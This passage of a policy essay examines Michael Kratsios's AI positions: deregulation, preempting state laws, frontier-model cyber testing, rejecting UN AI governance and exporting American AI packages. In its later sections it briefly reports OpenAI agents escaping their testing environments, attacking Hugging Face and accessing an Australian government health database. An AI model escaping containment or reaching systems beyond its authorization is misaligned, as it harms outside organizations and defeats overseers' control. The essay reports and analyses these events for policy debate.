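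EPIC asked OSTP to withdraw the request because it covered only what hinders AI, and Tech Policy Press' *OSTP’s Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* accused the office of starting from its conclusion. The criticism is slightly unfair, since one of the six questions is about how to change a law "while preserving regulatory objectives", but none is about whether any protection is missing.

Kratsios promised the Senate committee a summary of the rules that people named. Four months later, in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) told the House that his office was working with industry to relieve "undue regulatory burdens", but he did not name a rule that had changed as a result. He also supports Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let companies seek two-year waivers from federal rules through an OSTP-run program.

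### Preemption and the states

State laws are a separate obstacle. *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (Hendrix, 2025) contains the transcript of the September hearing, where Kratsios called a patchwork of state rules "anti-innovation" and said that it favors big companies with "armies of lawyers". In his written statement, *AI’ve Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025), he asked for limits on "balkanized rulemaking". The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop one such limit, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, from a budget bill.

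Fifty sets of rules would be costly for a startup. The Chamber counted more than 1,100 state AI bills in 2025, but most bills never become law, and some of the laws that pass spare small companies. California's frontier AI law, signed that September, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

It is also unclear which state laws the administration objects to. Under the Action Plan, the federal government would withhold AI funding from states with "burdensome" rules but respect states' right to pass "prudent" ones. Senator Gary Peters asked who would decide, and Kratsios said the agencies paying out the money would. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose funds for criminalizing the use of AI in sexual exploitation. Kratsios said he had no control over agencies' budgets.

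Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order relies on lawsuits, federal funding and Congress to counter state AI laws, because a president cannot repeal them by executive order. It set up a litigation task force at the Justice Department (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026) and told Kratsios and Sacks to draft a preemption proposal. The department has since joined a suit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

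The White House sent its proposals to Congress on March 20, 2026. Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) calls them the administration's most concrete statement yet of the federal approach it wants. The proposals cover seven areas, including child safety, and would override state laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI blueprint* (2026). A bipartisan draft in Congress in June would temporarily preempt some state laws.

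Kratsios rejects centralized control of AI by international bodies but supports it in Washington. These positions are consistent on democratic grounds, because Americans elect Congress, which has constitutional power over interstate commerce, but do not elect UN officials. His practical arguments are harder to reconcile with both positions. A company that sells in 50 countries also faces a patchwork of laws, which is a reason to want common international rules. He supports sandboxes because regulators learn from trials, but they could also learn from states that try different laws.

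The more important question is what would replace the state laws. Senator John Hickenlooper suggested a general federal law that would make companies disclose what their models can do and assess their risks. Kratsios answered that "a singular AI regulation" would lead the United States to follow Europe's approach. If Congress overrode the states without passing a general law, the national standard in many areas would be the older laws that Kratsios is asking agencies to loosen. The March proposals would fill part of that gap, for instance with limits on collecting children's data.

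### Testing frontier AI

Kratsios told CSIS that the government has a duty to test whether AI models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But he complained that Biden's officials were "manically obsessed with existential risk", whereas in the Action Plan it is one concern among about 90 others and "not front and center". He also mocked a threshold in Biden's order, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By July 2025, he said, more than 33 models had passed it. A fixed threshold does become outdated, but this one only required developers to report to the government and did not stop them from releasing their models.

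The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* kept a good deal of safety work. Its headings include biosecurity, research on how to interpret and control models, and evaluation of the national security risks of frontier AI. It also kept Biden's AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kratsios wants the center to work on measurement. He explained that experts test whether a model is a biological risk by trying to get dangerous answers out of it, which is slow and hard to standardize. He would settle how to test models before deciding what to test them for. That order makes sense for research, but companies keep releasing models in the meantime.

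In 2026 the administration became more worried about hacking after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious software vulnerabilities. Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on June 2.

Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting Kratsios and others, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,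 and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called this a "marked change" from Trump's hands-off approach. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stressed that the order compels nothing and postpones the decision about new rules. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department was already running voluntary tests of models before release, so the main novelty is the NSA's role. On paper, the order mostly fits what Kratsios said in 2025. It meets his objection to Biden's threshold, since officials can adjust a test of capabilities as models improve. But it singles out models for their capabilities before anyone has put them to a particular use, whereas he had argued that regulators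 should act according to how AI is used. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by PBS, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the NSA's criteria were vague.

The administration's conduct that summer was a bigger departure. It lifted export controls on two Anthropic models only after the company agreed to guardrails against their misuse for hacking. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a handful of approved organizations at the White House's request and in consultation with OSTP, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. In July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, still insisted there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

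Some companies would have preferred written rules. PYMNTS reported that a trade group representing AI developers asked for "a formal process" instead of one-off decisions. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed complaints from executives who had backed deregulation and now thought the crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Kratsios had told Congress that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty". A company has neither when it receives a request from officials who have just used export controls against a competitor, and it is not entirely free to refuse.

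Kratsios returned to the subject on Fox News in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for stronger government oversight. Amodei's call followed a July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, Hugging Face. Kratsios replied that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). He added that the government already has the tools it needs.

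This is hard to reconcile with his argument about the race with China. When Statecraft asked him in 2025 what he would say to people who fear where AI is heading, he answered that the United States could not hold back and assume that "the rest of the world is going to play along". A company that stops alone can't assume that its rivals will stop either. A right to pause also doesn't help outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in whether OpenAI stopped.

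## The rejection of global AI governance and the export of American AI

Kratsios thinks no international body should govern AI, and he offers other countries American technology instead. "Global AI governance" can mean anything from a binding treaty to an annual conference, and much of his dispute with the UN is about which of these he is rejecting.

### The Security Council speech of September 2025

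On September 24, 2025, South Korea convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI and international security, and Kratsios spoke for less than five minutes. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he began with America's commitment to AI innovation and its Action Plan, then said that AI could help soldiers and statesmen make faster and better decisions. He acknowledged that its misuse could erode deterrence, destabilize relations between countries and strengthen systems of political control. He said that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", as quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*.

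Kratsios's objections to global AI governance were mostly about concentrated power. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation, and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. Existential risk is the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it.

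The worry about tyranny is reasonable, because authoritarian governments belong to the UN and would help write its rules. Ma Zhaoxu, the Chinese vice minister who spoke just before Kratsios, wanted the UN to play the central role. But AI can also concentrate power without the UN. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who briefed the Council that day, had warned that a few companies or countries might gain such power by building the most capable systems. He had also said that he took existential risk seriously because nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow instructions, and that governments should plan for a loss of control even if the probability is small. Kratsios did not respond to this argument.

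Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for telling the UN that the organization would not dictate American policy. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objected that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help. Both can be right, since a country can refuse orders from the UN and still need agreements with other governments. Kratsios left room for such agreements when he praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", but the only cooperation he described in detail was commercial.

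Some of this skepticism predates the Trump administration. In April 2024, the Biden administration questioned the need for new UN institutions on AI in a confidential paper (Lynch, 2024, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*). It wanted the UN to strengthen its existing bodies. But a month earlier, it had led the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed by consensus.

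### Do the UN's new bodies fit his description?

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting. Its topics include safety, the needs of developing countries and how to make national rules compatible, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Neither body can issue binding rules, inspect laboratories or fine companies.

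Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, replied to Kratsios that regulation stays with states. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, defended the UN as the place for countries to agree on a shared approach, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Ma had welcomed both new bodies and attacked the practice of "erecting high fences around a small yard". Kratsios has criticized the same Biden policy, but China objects for a different reason, which is that it wants access to the restricted technology.

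Gill describes the two bodies accurately, but Kratsios has a better case about what some officials want them to become. At the same meeting, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a legally binding ban on weapons that operate without human control. When the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, he asked for a global governance system for AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

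The UN would still find it hard to impose such a system on the United States. General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, treaties bind only the countries that join them, and the United States can veto any binding resolution in the Security Council. Smaller countries have no veto, so they have more reason to fear for their sovereignty, yet most of them supported the new bodies. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Russia shares some of the American doubts. Its delegate told the Security Council in 2025 that AI as a general topic did not obviously fall within the Council's mandate.

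### The American AI stack

On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting the American AI stack, meaning chips, data centers, models and applications sold together. Two weeks later, in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) described the program to ministers from Asia-Pacific economies in Incheon, South Korea. American companies propose packages that also include cloud services, data systems and cybersecurity, with applications for fields such as health care and farming. The US government can then help finance the packages through loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

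He told the ministers that they could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or "take our offered handshake and make a deal". American suppliers would respect their independence, he said, because Americans are committed to property rights, freedom and even "endless lawsuits". He also acknowledged that governments cannot always send sensitive data to a closed model, which runs on its developer's terms. He recommended open models to these governments because they can run them on their own computers.

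Kratsios developed the offer at the AI summit in New Delhi on February 20, 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he again totally rejected global governance of AI and complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". The Dialogue's first full session was still five months away. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that no country can build the whole AI stack alone and that those that try will fall behind in the meantime.

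He announced several measures to make the offer more practical. A National Champions Initiative would integrate local companies' products into the American packages. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help public services use AI. These measures address two obstacles he had identified in poorer countries, a lack of money and technical skill. He did not name a completed sale in either speech.

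In New Delhi Kratsios also cited nuclear power as a technology that fear had held back. But the United States did not have to choose between exporting nuclear technology and supporting global governance of it. In the 1950s President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program offered reactors and training to other countries, and his proposal also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspections made the technology safer to sell, because they check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

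### What India would control

India is a useful test because Kratsios made his case there and the country has many engineers and AI companies of its own. Suppose India bought a data center with American chips, an open model for government services, and a subscription to a more capable closed model.

| Part of the package | What India would control | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | The site, the building and who may use it | Imported equipment and spare parts |
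| Chips | Their everyday use after delivery | American designs, and US export rules for the next order |
| Open model | Its own copy and any changes it makes | The developer, for newer versions |
| Closed model | Which data it sends | A company that can change or withdraw the service |
| Rules | Indian law on data and AI | US law, which also binds the supplier |

"They build it; it's yours," Kratsios said of American data centers. This is mostly true of the building and the open model, but the supply of chips still depends on decisions in Washington, as India had already seen. Biden's "diffusion" rule would have put India in a second tier of countries with limits on how many advanced chips they could buy. Trump withdrew the rule before it took effect, which helped India. Closed models carry a similar risk, since the Commerce Department temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's models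 in 2026.

An American company has also withdrawn a service in India. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Kratsios could point out that a lawsuit solved the problem, as he had promised in Incheon, but a European decision had still led an American company to cut off an Indian customer.

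Kratsios's bargain is fairly sensible for India if India keeps more than one supplier and uses open models for essential services, because turning to Chinese suppliers would create a different dependence and building everything at home would take many years. His colleagues do not always promise as much. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered "innovation sovereignty", measured by a country's "ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios had promised infrastructure, data and models "under your control", but a country could meet Helberg's standard without controlling the AI it uses.

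### Whether exported standards are a form of governance

Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States was not "imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in". He had spoken more favorably of lock-in the previous July, when he discussed 5G mobile networks at Meridian, a center for diplomacy in Washington. China's Huawei had become the default supplier in much of the world, and many countries found its equipment too cumbersome to replace even after hearing about the security concerns, according to Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. He wanted American technology to become the default in AI, a position that is valuable partly because customers find it hard to switch.

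A country that builds on American AI also accepts many American decisions. US companies decide what their models refuse to do, and US law determines who may buy the chips. Kratsios's new AI Agent Standards Initiative supports industry-led standards for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. If most countries use American agents, these standards could affect those countries as much as a UN agreement would, and their parliaments would have little say in them. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa risked "digital colonialism" when outsiders controlled its technology and data.

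Kratsios answers that buyers choose freely and that American products win "on the merits". Governments can refuse a contract or combine several suppliers, but they can also refuse to join a treaty, so free choice does not by itself distinguish his approach from international agreements. Switching suppliers also becomes more expensive once a buyer has trained its staff and built its services around one system. The objection would be much weaker if buyers could replace one part of an American package without replacing the rest. Kratsios says he wants an open and interoperable system, which would allow this, but a company that hopes to keep its customers has some reason to make switching difficult.

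### The Security Council speech of September 2026

Kratsios returned to the Security Council on September 23, 2026, amid much greater anxiety about AI. As the General Assembly opened, the UN's scientific panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from its testing environments before the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had endorsed a coordinated slowdown, which Trump rejected, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). The day before the meeting, Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme", Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

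France had called the meeting, the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that international cooperation would be necessary. Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel, called the dangers "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei asked countries to agree to keep AI from building biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

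Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance structures. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he rejected any globalist system for controlling superintelligence and told other countries to make laws for their own people, as Americans do. He still wanted a cooperative system built on infrastructure that each country controls.

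Kratsios reaches the same conclusion as in 2025, but his argument has changed. In 2025 he treated existential risk as an ideological fixation. In the reported passages of the 2026 speech, he argues that even serious worries do not justify a pause. This position is easier to defend, because someone can take a danger seriously and still think that a pause would hand the lead to China. But it also requires more support, since he now has to show that national measures are enough.

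His remark about "drift" implies that countries may discuss AI, but it casts suspicion on even a powerless forum because of what the forum might become. In 2025 he had objected to bodies that assert control.

Kratsios probably used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the word is less of a change than it appears. It usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but Trump had announced the day before that US documents would call all AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The speech is therefore weak evidence of what Kratsios thinks about machines more capable than people.

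News from Australia that day was a harder test of his argument. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can pass its own laws, but it cannot easily supervise tests in an American laboratory. National laws would protect it only if the United States regulated OpenAI well enough or the two governments agreed on what the company must do. Better global rules might not have prevented the intrusion either, but in this case too little control over AI weakened Australia's sovereignty.

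Britain wanted a single set of global safety standards, and France wanted countries to write rules together through the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models and warned against "digital hegemony". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's position even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. The White House was not completely isolated, because Russia's delegate also said that each country should decide on its own controls (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). But Russia, unlike Kratsios, called for an inclusive, consensus-based dialogue between governments.

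### The agreement with China on AI incidents

Two days after the speech, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to discuss the same risks. They established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

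Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The quoted commitments are more modest and do not define an incident, require either country to report one, or limit what anyone may build. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, called the Chinese account "light on details".

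The agreement fits Kratsios's doctrine fairly well. Two governments made it, it created no international body, and either can presumably withdraw. But it is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the UN's Global Dialogue, which is also for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. His remaining objection must be to the UN as a forum, or to what its discussions might lead to. Bilateral channels can also lead to wider agreements. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in June 1963 did not limit any weapons, but less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which more than a hundred other countries eventually joined.

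The agreement also does not help third countries such as Australia. Washington could offer them similar channels one at a time without departing from Kratsios's doctrine, but this would be slow if agents broke into systems in dozens of countries at once.
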